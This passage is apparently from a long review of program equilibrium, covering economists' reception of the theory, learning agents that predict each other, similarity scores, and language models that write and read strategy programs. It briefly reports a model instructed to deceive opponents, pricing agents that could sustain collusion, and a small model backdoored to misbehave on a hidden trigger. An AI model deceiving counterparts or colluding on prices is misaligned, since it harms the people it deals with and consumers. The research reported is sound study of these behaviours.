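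These algorithms respond to past prices and don't need to prove anything about their competitors. Some explanations attribute their behaviour to flaws in how they learn. Abada and Lambin suggest that the algorithms explore too few alternatives, and that more exploration moves prices towards the competitive level. Dou, Goldstein and Ji find a similar problem in simulated financial trading, where random losses can teach an algorithm to avoid aggressive trading, after which it never learns that such trading might be profitable.

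Another group of models comes closer to a program game because each seller's strategy is its choice of algorithm, which sets its price in response to rivals' prices. But the algorithms observe only prices, so rivals would not notice if a seller switched to another algorithm that would have charged the same prices so far.

Economic research on AI agents in 2026 also drew on older tools. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) propose treating an AI agent as a worker whose effort its employer cannot see. For instance, a provider may answer a sensitive request with a cheap model when the customer wants an expensive one. Their remedy is a contract that pays according to results.

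In one experiment Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe, the customer checks the length of the answer, which costs nothing, and pays for a closer inspection only if the answer is short. The contract pays $0.47 for a short answer that passes inspection and $0.03 for a long one. The customer does 14 per cent better with this contract than with the best simpler one. The problem they study arises because the customer cannot see inside the system, and they do not consider agents that read each other's code.

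None of these economists uses the provability results in a model or proof, so the results fail the second test here. There is little evidence that the results have changed what economists teach or assume. Hadfield and Koh treat new equilibrium concepts as an open question and credit Tennenholtz with the existing concept.

### No new payoffs

One explanation is that the provability results offered economists no new equilibrium payoffs. Folk theorems covered program games before 2014. Kalai and colleagues had called the potential of conditional commitments "essentially unlimited", and Fortnow had proved an even more general folk theorem in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008).

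Kalai and colleagues proved that when two players know the game, equilibria can reach every feasible payoff at or above the minimax level. No equilibrium can go below that level, so new kinds of programs cannot add any equilibrium payoffs, cooperative or otherwise.

Critch (2019) points out in the abstract of *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* that programs using proofs can do better than Nash equilibrium and also better than correlated equilibrium, in which players follow private recommendations based on a shared random signal. This is true relative to the base game, where defection dominates, but CliqueBot does equally well.

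MIRI's *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* (2016) gives the usual reply, that proofs add robustness because programs no longer need identical source code. The value of this robustness depends on how hard it is for players to agree on the same code. Suppose two players both want to submit CliqueBot and choose the same version with probability m. Each can expect a payoff of 3m + (1 − m), or 1 + 2m. Two DupocBots with high enough proof-search limits each get 3, so the advantage of using proofs is 2(1 − m), ignoring the effort of searching for them. This advantage falls from 1.8 when m is 0.1 to 0.1 when m is 0.95.

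In many economic settings, m is close to 1. Two firms that negotiate a contract sign the same document, and states can copy each other's laws. Hadfield and Koh mention that a supplier might sell competing firms AI agents that are good at keeping prices high. If the firms received identical copies, CliqueBot's test would be enough for the agents to recognise each other. But Hadfield and Koh note that firms often adapt the models they buy to their own data, and the copies would then no longer match. The provability results matter most for players who have not coordinated, or whose programs have changed since they coordinated.

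The no-new-payoffs argument therefore explains why a theorist interested in the set of equilibrium payoffs would see little to add. Robustness can still have economic value, because players who fail to coordinate on the same program text lose payoffs that players using proofs would keep.

### Many equilibria

Another objection is that the theory does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and proofs give players no reason to choose a cooperative program over DefectBot.

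Suppose a share c of opponents are CooperateBots, a share d are DupocBots, and the rest are DefectBots. DupocBot cooperates with the first two groups, so its expected payoff is 1 + 2c + 2d. DefectBot exploits only the CooperateBots, so its expected payoff is 1 + 4c. DupocBot therefore does better than DefectBot only when DupocBots outnumber CooperateBots. If there are no CooperateBots, even a small chance of meeting a DupocBot makes DupocBot the better choice.

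In Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, giving programs more information about each other increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that simulated populations reached. This partly answers the objection, but the experiments cover only one game and a chosen list of programs, and they do not settle how players should divide the gains when several cooperative outcomes are available.

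Economists' own models also have many equilibria, so this alone cannot explain why they gave program equilibrium so little attention. Repeated games have many equilibria, and economists still use them. Peters and Troncoso Valverde, in *A Folk Theorem for Competing Mechanisms*, observe that games between competing mechanisms usually have many equilibrium outcomes, some of which look collusive. In Bastianello and Ismail's model, every combination of actions can be an equilibrium outcome when there are four or more players, because the players can choose strategies that give any lone deviator the worst payoff in the game. Bastianello and Ismail therefore look for equilibria that also withstand joint deviations by groups of players.

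### Reliable access to code

A third explanation is that economists rarely encounter players who can verify each other's programs. A commenter on LaVictoire's announcement of *Robust Cooperation* made this point at the time, saying that most real-world cooperation depends on kinship, repeated contact or reputation, and that people rarely meet a stranger whose source code they can reliably read.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) lists similar difficulties for commitment through code. The other side may be unable to inspect all of the code, or its owner may change it after inspection. Familiar commitment devices have weaknesses too. Contracts leave cases out and are costly to enforce, and reputations work only if others can observe behaviour and the players are patient. A program that another player could fully verify would avoid some of these problems, but verifying it may be just as hard as enforcing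 a contract.

Current AI systems are hard to inspect. Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody fully understands how large neural networks turn inputs into outputs, and that the leading companies keep their data and training methods secret. Even an agent's owner may not know what it is trying to achieve. A FairBot that received such a system's complete description might find no proof that the system would cooperate, and would then defect.

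Supporters of open-source game theory reply that software could become easier to verify as AI agents do more business with each other. Levine expects that programs could become transparent to one another in a way that people cannot. Duclaux and colleagues, however, call full transparency a strong assumption. They ask how much information a designer should let programs have, an approach they borrow from information design, a branch of economics.

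The lack of readable code helps explain why economists rarely use program games. It does less to explain why they cite Tennenholtz more than the provability papers, because his programs must also read each other's text and bind their players. But programs that use proofs must also be able to reason about the code they read.

### Private information

Economists who studied conditional commitments were often more interested in private information than in differently worded programs. Firms seldom know each other's costs, and buyers seldom know what a seller would accept. Peters and Szentes focused on games with private information, and *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* also studied them, citing Tennenholtz as well as Kalai and colleagues. These papers appeared in 2012 and 2013, so economists were already working on private information before *Robust Cooperation* came out.

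The provability papers did not follow them and instead examine which programs cooperate when the game is already known. FairBot can prove that its opponent will cooperate, but the proof does not help a player decide whether the opponent's private information makes an agreement worth accepting.

AI researchers later recognised the gap. In an earlier version of *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton say that private information causes pervasive inefficiencies, which the literature on program equilibrium had neglected. The paper's devices for conditional disclosure show that program games can address the economists' question, but the program they wrote for it relies on simulation, so the extension gave economists a reason to look at program games but not to use Löb's theorem.

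### Whether game theory is ill-equipped

Critch and colleagues interpret the limited uptake differently. They argue that game theory is poorly equipped to study program equilibria, because even the outcome of a single match between two short programs can be hard to predict. They included simple exercises because they expected many economists to find their methods unfamiliar. They call Tennenholtz's way of reaching cooperation fairly trivial and think the game theory literature had underestimated what happens when players can read each other's code.

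Critch and colleagues see little point in modelling designers as being in equilibrium if they cannot foresee what their programs will do. They want researchers to understand individual matches first, and hope the theory will eventually make accurate predictions that experienced practitioners would not expect.

Their mistake about DIMCID shows how hard these matches are to predict, but economists can prove folk theorems without predicting them, by using programs whose behaviour is easy to understand. A designer can verify that two CliqueBots, or two DupocBots that cooperate, are in equilibrium without knowing how any other program works.

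That option is less useful when the programs already exist and nobody chose them for being easy to analyse. A regulator who wants to know whether two companies' pricing agents will collude has to predict what those particular agents will do. The folk theorem shows only that collusion is one of many possible equilibrium outcomes. Critch and colleagues' methods have a stronger case here, but so far they have predicted the behaviour only of short programs written for the purpose, and companies' agents are mostly neural networks.

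## Neural networks that observe each other, 2020 to 2026

A neural network computes its output from its input using a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through many small changes, each meant to improve the network's results. The definition of program equilibrium covers neural networks because a network is a program that another player could read. But CliqueBot, FairBot and DupocBot rely on features that a trained network usually lacks.

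CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights end up with different weights, even if they behave alike, and one more training step makes a copy differ from its original.

The argument that two DupocBots cooperate starts from the line of code that makes each program cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A trained network contains no such line, and nobody knows how to derive a general rule for a large network's behaviour from its weights. A record of the network's calculations would prove what it does with one particular input. But if that input describes an opponent whose action depends on the network's own action, the regress returns, because working out either action requires first working out the other.

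Size is another obstacle. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that if two networks read each other's weights, at least one must take in a network at least as large as itself. Most successful networks are far larger than their inputs, and the authors knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks to read each other in full.

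A player in Tennenholtz's game can pick any program in the set, but training adjusts a network's weights in small steps. Two networks can therefore remain at mutual defection even when other weights would give a cooperative equilibrium.

### Learners that predict each other

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, avoided the other obstacles by using very simple programs, so that only the training problem remained. Each program consists of four adjustable probabilities:

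- the probability of predicting the opponent's action instead of acting without looking;
- the probability of cooperating when acting without looking;
- the probability of cooperating after predicting cooperation;
- the probability of cooperating after predicting defection.

At least 0.1 per cent of the time, a program must act without predicting its opponent, which prevents endless mutual prediction as GroundedFairBot's coin does. One possible setting of the probabilities produces GroundedFairBot. The learners play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0, adjust their probabilities, and play again.

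A naive learner treats the opponent's program as fixed and changes its own in the direction that raises its expected payoff fastest, a method called gradient ascent. Pairs of naive learners ended up always defecting, even though each could predict the other.

Defecting adds 10 to a player's payoff whatever the opponent does, and the opponent's cooperation adds 30. Cooperating more often therefore raises a player's payoff only if the opponent's probability of cooperating rises by more than a third as much as the player's own. At the start of training, each program cooperates with probability close to one half, whether it predicts cooperation or defection. Cooperating more often therefore barely changes how often the opponent cooperates, so both learners move towards defection.

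Hutter also started naive learners close to GroundedFairBot, with the first three probabilities at about 95 per cent and the last at about 5 per cent. The opponent's response is then 0.95 × (0.95 − 0.05), or about 0.86, well above one third. The learners cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps. When cooperating gives the higher payoff, a naive learner cooperates more in every situation, including after predicting defection, and it predicts less often. Both changes weaken the response that the other learner faces. If the response falls below one third, defecting gives the higher payoff again. Maintaining the threat of punishment would help a learner only by influencing the opponent's later behaviour, which the naive calculation ignores.

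Two existing methods take that later behaviour into account. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), player A does not simply increase its payoff V_A(a, b), where a and b are the two players' current settings. It increases

V_A(a, b + η × the direction in which B's payoff rises fastest).

The second entry is B's predicted setting after its next adjustment, and η determines how far ahead A looks. Because the direction of B's adjustment depends on a, A can choose a setting that leads B to cooperate more. The other method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), limits how strongly a learner tries to steer its opponent.

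With either method, mutual cooperation became the usual outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation was almost certain when η was about three times the actual learning rate. Two LOLA learners then averaged about 29.8 after 1,000 steps, just below the 30 for full cooperation. When η was thirty times the learning rate, the average fell to 23.9 because the learners predicted too far ahead. Learners can therefore find conditional cooperation if they take each other's learning into account.

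The learners' programs were not copies of GroundedFairBot or of each other. In a typical pair, one learner often defected when it acted without looking, while the other was more likely to cooperate after predicting defection. Payoffs kept fluctuating, so the learners had not reached an exact equilibrium.

The methods helped much less in Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 30. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. If neither swerves, both get −30. Two naive learners settle on one driver always swerving, for an average payoff of 20. A LOLA learner with η = 3 got 33 against one with η = 1, which got about 10, but two learners with η = 3 averaged about 21. When Hutter used simplified versions of LOLA and SOS with a large η, each learner acted as if the other would give way, and both often went straight. Chicken has two equilibria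 in which only one driver swerves, and predicting the opponent does not determine which driver that will be.

### A single number instead of the code

Oesterheld and colleagues replace the opponent's code with a single number that measures how different the two players' programs are. This number plays the same role as the noisy signals in Levine and Pesendorfer's model. It might come from a trusted mediator, or from evidence that the same code base produced both programs.

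In the simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. The payoffs are 4 for exploiting, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and both always cooperate. If player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so player 1 cooperates only when the random amount is at most 0.8, which happens 80 per cent of the time. Player 2 cooperates 90 per cent of the time. Player 1 gains 0.2 from its own defections but loses 0.3 from player 2's, so its payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. No other change raises its payoff above 3, so two thresholds of 1 are an equilibrium.

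The result depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for exploiting were 5 instead of 4, player 1 would get 3.08 by lowering the threshold to 0.9, and full cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. The amount of noise matters less than its shape. Doubling the range of the random amounts has no effect if the players also double their thresholds. However, full cooperation is never an equilibrium if the noise has no upper limit.

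Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For any pair of strategies that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs, some measure of difference makes that pair an equilibrium outcome. The measure in their proof is 0 if the players submit an agreed pair of programs and 1 otherwise, so whoever computes it has to check the programs for a match, as CliqueBot does.

A second theorem shows that more natural measures allow fewer outcomes. It covers symmetric games in which each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action. The measure must treat the players alike, be lowest for copies and give little information when it is high. Any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on then gives both players the same payoff. A similarity score can therefore rule out the very unequal agreements that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

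### Training networks to use the score

To test whether networks can learn such equilibria, Oesterheld and colleagues built a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each action is a function from inputs to outputs. One fixed function represents full cooperation and another full defection, but players can also choose functions between or beyond these two. Each player receives −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The difference score is the average distance between the two networks' outputs on random inputs, plus noise. The networks take turns training, each against the other's current version.

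In 26 runs that started from random weights, the networks ended close to mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating with similar opponents is the best reply to a network that does the same. Against almost any other network, the best reply is to defect, so neither network gains by cooperating first.

The authors therefore added a preparatory stage, in which each network trains separately to do well against its own copy and against randomly generated networks. After this stage, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly closer to full cooperation than to full defection, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

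The preparation gives the networks most of the solution, and they quickly became less cooperative once they trained against each other. It also teaches them to tell copies from random networks, which may not help against an opponent that has learned to defect but otherwise resembles them. The experiment shows that training can preserve some cooperation based on similarity, but not that training would produce it without the preparation.

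Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine language models that had no special training for the task. Each model was given a score for how similar it was to its opponent, such as 70 per cent, and then played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated once the score reached a level between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but never at 100 per cent.

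Cooperation in the language-model experiment differs from the equilibrium that Oesterheld and colleagues describe. In their game, a player who submits a less cooperative program changes the score that the opponent sees. In the experiment, the score is fixed before the model decides, so defecting cannot affect it. When models cooperated, they often reasoned that a similar opponent would probably make the same choice.

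Kundu and colleagues formalise this reasoning by assuming that if one player changes strategy, the other makes the same change with probability b. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always cooperates can gain 2 by being the only one to defect, but loses 3 if only the opponent defects. Adding a small chance of defecting therefore raises the player's expected payoff unless b is at least two thirds. For the same reason, GroundedFairBot can cooperate outright at most one third of the time with these payoffs.

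Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated more when the prompt based the score on coin tosses or die rolls, which contain no information about how the opponent will play. The increase in cooperation may therefore depend little on what the scores measure, and anyone who could supply false scores could exploit such models.

### When gradient ascent turns towards cooperation

Todorov and colleagues bring the opponent's parameters directly into each player's behaviour. Player 1 chooses a number θ₁ and player 2 chooses θ₂, both between −5 and 5. Their probabilities of cooperating are

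p₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and p₂ = σ(θ₂ + γθ₁),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ determines how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's parameter. If γ is zero, neither program observes the other.

Suppose both parameters start at zero, so each player cooperates half the time, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If player 1 raises θ₁ by a small amount h, the effect on player 1's payoff has two parts.

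1. Player 1's own probability of cooperating rises by h/4, because the slope of σ at zero is one quarter. Cooperating costs player 1 an average of 1.5, since it costs 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The loss is 1.5h/4.
2. Player 2's probability of cooperating rises by γh/4. Player 2's cooperation is worth 3 to player 1 when player 1 cooperates and 4 when player 1 defects, for an average of 3.5. The gain is 3.5γh/4.

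The gain exceeds the loss when γ is above 1.5/3.5, or 3/7. Two selfish learners that start near the midpoint move towards cooperation above this threshold and towards defection below it. For Hutter's payoffs, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/3. In simulations of four games, with 20 random starts for each value of γ, learning switched direction near the predicted threshold.

The threshold rises as the players become more cooperative. If both cooperate with probability p, the formula gives a threshold of (1 + p)/(4 − p) for these payoffs, which is one quarter near full defection and two thirds near full cooperation. With a coupling of 0.5, two learners with the same starting parameters would therefore stop at cooperating two thirds of the time. The threshold near full cooperation also explains why the similarity example fails when exploiting pays 5, since the opponent's cooperation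 there falls only half as fast as the player's own.

### A direction is not an equilibrium

The threshold describes small changes, but an equilibrium must withstand every change a player could make. With a coupling of 0.7, learning leads towards the corner where both parameters are 5 and both players almost always cooperate. A small step away from the corner lowers a player's payoff, so gradient ascent stays there. But if player 1 takes a large step, from 5 to about −4.7, while player 2 stays at 5, player 1's payoff rises from 3 to about 3.96, because player 1 cooperates only 23 per cent of the time while player 2 still cooperates 85 per cent of the time.

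Todorov and colleagues check a corner by holding one player's parameter fixed and calculating the other player's payoff over the whole range of the other parameter. With a coupling of 1.5, the cooperative corner passes this test. A player who moves from 5 to −5 reduces the opponent's probability of cooperating to about 8 per cent.

The second result depends heavily on which programs the players may submit. At a coupling of 1.5, a player whose opponent is at 5 cooperates at least 92 per cent of the time, whatever parameter that player chooses, so no available parameter amounts to DefectBot. The coupling makes the opponent respond to a player's choice, but it also takes away much of the player's control over its own action.

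In their last experiment, small neural networks determine the probabilities. Each network has one coefficient for its own player's parameter and another for the opponent's. Near the midpoint, the ratio of the second to the first acts as γ, so the threshold is still 3/7. When training could also change these coefficients, networks that started with a ratio of 1.5 reached high joint payoffs. Networks that started with both coefficients at zero did not reliably learn to cooperate, even though they could represent cooperation. As with Hutter's naive learners, making a program more responsive helps its player mainly by changing the opponent's incentives, and the gradient does not include that benefit.

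### Partial information and hidden changes

Each of these models fixes what the players can observe, whereas Duclaux and colleagues let a designer vary this. In their model, a program receives a belief instead of the opponent's code. The belief lists the programs the opponent might have submitted, with a probability for each. A transparency map determines which belief each submitted program produces.

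Their version of DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the programs that it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called caution. For example, if it believes that the opponent is DupocBot with probability 0.7 and DefectBot with probability 0.3, it cooperates if its caution is 0.6 but not if it is 0.8. Unlike the original DupocBot, it is exploitable, because it can cooperate based on a correct proof about one program when the opponent has submitted a different one that defects.

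If both players can always change their action undetected, the only equilibria without randomising are those of the base game, as when there is no transparency. This requires every group of programs that produce the same belief to include at least one program for each action. With full transparency, each group contains only one program, so the condition fails.

Networks that can be tested but not read may well meet the condition. If an opponent sees only how a network responds to a set of test inputs, the network's owner can change its behaviour on every other input unnoticed. Tests, like simulations, can then deter defection only if the network cannot distinguish them from the real game. An average similarity score has a related weakness, since it may barely change when the network's behaviour changes only on inputs the average rarely covers.

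Duclaux and colleagues rely on experiments for cases between full detection and none. They use the same eight programs as in their simulations with full transparency, and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. One type of transparency map makes programs harder to tell apart if they act alike against most opponents, and the other makes them harder to tell apart if their code is similar. The transparency level, from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removes.

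At each caution level, full cooperation appeared at a sharp transparency threshold. With a caution of 0.8 and maps based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for maps based on behaviour and 0.07 for maps based on code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

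Below the threshold, populations settled on defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled. These results assume that DupocBot fails to find the proofs whose length is still unknown. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The numbers also depend on the chosen programs and maps, so a transparency of 0.48 has no direct meaning for a pair of neural networks. Duclaux and colleagues expect that applying the theory to large networks will require tools that identify which parts of a network's computation determine its behaviour.

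### Reading a program out of the weights

Language models can already translate some small neural networks into readable programs. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, gave a language model the weights of networks that play repeated games. Each network had 1,218 weights and followed an exact rule with few internal states. The language model recovered the rule in 62 of 66 replies, including all 18 about trained networks. A rule with so few states is short enough to check completely, so another program could prove properties of it.

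Larger trained networks are harder to read. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied networks that play simple video games. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written a network's weights itself, in effect compiling a program into them, language models translated the weights into code that chose the same move in all 49,189 situations tested. But for networks that the researchers trained on three new games, Astra recovered where objects appear on the board and mostly missed how the game works, such as what each action does. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly describes the reading it tested as "local arithmetic plus priors", not as tracing how information flows through the weights.

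Cooperation also requires noticing small changes, and the evidence for that ability is weaker. When Crayton changed two weights to alter a network's action in one state, the language model correctly identified where play first went wrong in only 5 of 18 replies. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to pick out a small language model trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. It succeeded in all 10 runs when the tampering happened during the original training and in 7 of 10 when it happened afterwards, but it never found the trigger or described the bad behaviour. A player could treat such a warning as a reason to defect, but the absence of a warning would not prove that the opponent will cooperate.

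*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses the term "representational bottleneck" for the difficulty of making one network respond to another's strategy. It solves this by having language models write the strategies as source code, which the other agent can read directly.

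## Language models that write and read programs, 2025 and 2026

A language model can write its strategy as a short program and analyse a program written by another model, so researchers can run program games with general-purpose AI systems without needing them to read each other's weights. Earlier attempts with human programmers had gone badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which every program received its opponent's source code. The three highest-ranked programs ignored the code and chose their moves at random. A second tournament in 2014 gave programs a built-in tool for simulating their opponents, so they no longer had to analyse the code.

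### Predicting what a program will do

In December 2025, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models read strategies. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the Axelrod library, a public collection written in Python. The programs have between 23 and 278 lines, and 85 make random choices. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the correct answers.

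A model might recognise a well-known strategy by its name, so the researchers made two further versions of each program. In one, they removed all comments and gave the strategies meaningless names. In the other, they also replaced the names of functions and variables with random strings, although about 2 per cent of these programs still contained traces of the original name. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for some of the models.

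| Model | Original code | Strategies renamed | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |

By default, OpenAI's o4-mini reasons before it answers. The figures for the other four models are from runs in which they were told to reason step by step. Without that instruction, Mistral Small was right about the original code only 40.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. All the models were less accurate on programs that make random choices.

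An error rate of 12 per cent need not prevent cooperation. Suppose two players each cooperate if they judge the other's program to be cooperative, and each judgement has an independent 12 per cent chance of being wrong. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player expects about 2.87. A player who submits DefectBot instead expects only 1.48, because the opponent mistakes it for a cooperator 12 per cent of the time. But errors are unlikely to be random in a real contest. A player can try to exploit a reader by looking for a program that the reader misjudges, and the Axelrod strategies were not written to deceive language models.

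The test also leaves out the main difficulty of program games. Its fixed opponent always cooperates, so predicting a program never requires working out what the opponent predicts in return.

### Games between submitted programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, play each other. Each copy received one of three instructions. The first was to maximise its score. The cooperative instruction was to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent. The deceptive instruction was to mislead the opponent wherever this would help. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, for ten rounds each time. In each round, both models wrote a new program to play the game for them.

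One game was a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten moves. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid that always contains one red and one blue coin. A player gets 1 point for taking either coin, but loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Players cooperate by not taking each other's coins.

Before writing a program, the model saw the opponent's program from the previous round and the history of the games so far. During the game, the new program received the text of the opponent's current program. Tennenholtz's definition includes only the program's reading during the game. The programs had to do this with ordinary text-processing tools, so a model's skill at understanding code did not automatically carry over to the program it wrote.

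The researchers traced how much the opponent's text influenced each program's calculations. In both games, this influence was greatest in the first round and then dropped sharply. At the start there is no history, so the opponent's code is the only evidence about its strategy. In later rounds, a model could study the opponent's previous program and write a reply that responded to moves during the game. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged that only 9.9 per cent of the programs from the second round onwards were developed independently of the opponent's last program.

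In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs no access to the opponent's code. Much of the cooperation therefore came from repetition, an effect economists had explained long before program games. Repetition does not fully explain it, though, because the prompts gave the number of moves in each game. Two copies of tit for tat are not in equilibrium in such a game, since a player who defects only on the last move gains 2 points. CliqueBot would prevent this deviation by detecting the changed text and defecting from the start. The models had the information needed for such a program but mostly stopped using it.

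Models given the deceptive instruction made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints often, but surprisingly, they did not score much more than their opponents. Models given the cooperative instruction mostly wrote defences and lost a moderate number of points to the other two types.

The researchers used the average payoffs between the three types to simulate which instructions would spread in a mixed population. In the Coin Game, every population ended up with only the models that simply maximised their score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive instruction, depending on its starting mixture.

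Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the results approximate program equilibria. The simulation compares only three instructions given to one model, while a program equilibrium must withstand every program a player could submit, so a type can survive in the simulation even if someone could write a program that exploits it.

In a separate experiment, they asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Two copies wrote their programs independently, and the programs then played a 20-move Prisoner's Dilemma. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated on the previous move. The prompt suggested counting how often the opponent's text contained "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE". Like the crude program that searched for the word "defect", such a test depends on the opponent's wording rather than its behaviour.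 The prompt also suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so the high rate of cooperation does not show that the programs recognised their similarity.

### Writing a best response

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, also from December 2025, uses language models to improve programs. One player's program stays fixed while o4-mini writes a program to play against it. The system runs the two programs together and returns any error messages and a record of the moves and payoffs. The model comments on what went wrong, and the system uses these comments to revise the instructions for the next attempt. After several attempts, the players swap roles. The method returns the pair of programs with the highest total payoff found at any stage.

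The researchers first tried three games in which each player chooses one of three actions and both receive the same payoff. The hardest was the Climbing Game.

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b | Player 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays c** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The players do best if both choose a, which pays them 11 each, but a player who chooses a alone risks getting −30. The programs reached the payoff of 11 immediately and kept it. They also found the best outcome in the other two games, in one of them after a single revision.

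The method was less successful on the fourth task. Two agents had to collect food on a grid, and both had to pick up each item at the same time. Some attempts came close to the best known score, but the average fluctuated and fell towards the end, so the method returned the programs from the sixteenth step.

These experiments do not test whether program equilibrium can overcome a conflict of interest, because the players share the same payoffs in the three small games and the foraging task is fully cooperative. In the Climbing Game, (a, a) is already a Nash equilibrium. The model reads the opponent's code while writing its own program, but the finished program does not receive that code as an input. If the opponent later switched to another program, the finished program could not detect or punish the change.

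### A tournament with models from 2026

AI companies have since released much stronger models than those in the two studies from 2025. In August 2026, Glass published a tournament that uses newer models and has players submit strategies in prose instead of code. He argues that a program could now send the opponent's code to a language model and act on the model's analysis. The description of the strategy would then determine the program's behavior, so the code around it is unnecessary.

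The first player receives 60 units and either keeps them all or shares them equally with the second. Each additional unit is worth less than the one before, so 30 units are worth 3.43 points and 60 are worth 4.11. A language model reads both players' strategies and determines what the first player's strategy requires. Each pair of strategies meets twice, with the roles reversed. Over the two meetings, a player gets 7.55 points for keeping when the opponent shares, 6.87 if both share, 4.11 if both keep, and 3.43 for sharing when the opponent keeps. These payoffs have the same order as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

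The main tournament had nine strategies, and Claude Opus 4.6 made all 81 decisions. When Glass repeated the decisions with other models, GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. The strategy Mirror had the highest score, 59.06 points. It shares with an opponent if and only if the opponent would share with it. The strategy that always shares got 48.08, and the one that always takes got 40.43.

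Mirror's rule has the ambiguity that Rubinstein found in "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates". When Mirror meets its own copy, the rule allows both to share or both to take. With each of the three models as judge, the copies shared. Glass attributes this to the judge rather than the strategy, so a different judge could make the same two texts defect. For two FairBots, by contrast, Löb's theorem settles the outcome for any proof system that meets its conditions.

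According to Glass, cooperation through proofs is brittle because programs that behave alike but have different code cannot recognise each other. This is true of CliqueBot but not of FairBots, which cooperate even when their code differs. A language model can handle a wider range of texts, including vague ones that no proof system could, but the players have to accept its mistakes. The models disagreed on five decisions, all of them borderline, such as whether a strategy counted as helping exploiters.

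The tournament satisfies the assumption that programs bind their players, because the judge applies the submitted text and its author cannot intervene. But everyone always taking is still a Nash equilibrium. Glass argues that uncertain players should avoid always taking, because another strategy in the tournament never does worse and sometimes does better.

In simulations that strongly favoured high-scoring strategies, about 80 per cent of the random starting populations settled on a mixture of strategies that punishes anyone who shares with exploiters, including those who always share. The rest settled on a mixture that protects those who always share. As in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's simulations, the result is an equilibrium only among the strategies that someone entered.

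### Contracts that carry themselves out

Two other studies from 2026 let models negotiate contracts. They differ mainly in whether the contract binds the models that agree to it.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-player game on a board of sixteen squares. Each player tries to reach the opposite corner and must give up a chip of the matching colour for every square they enter. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue ones, so they often need each other's help. Players get 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip if they reach the corner, and nothing otherwise.

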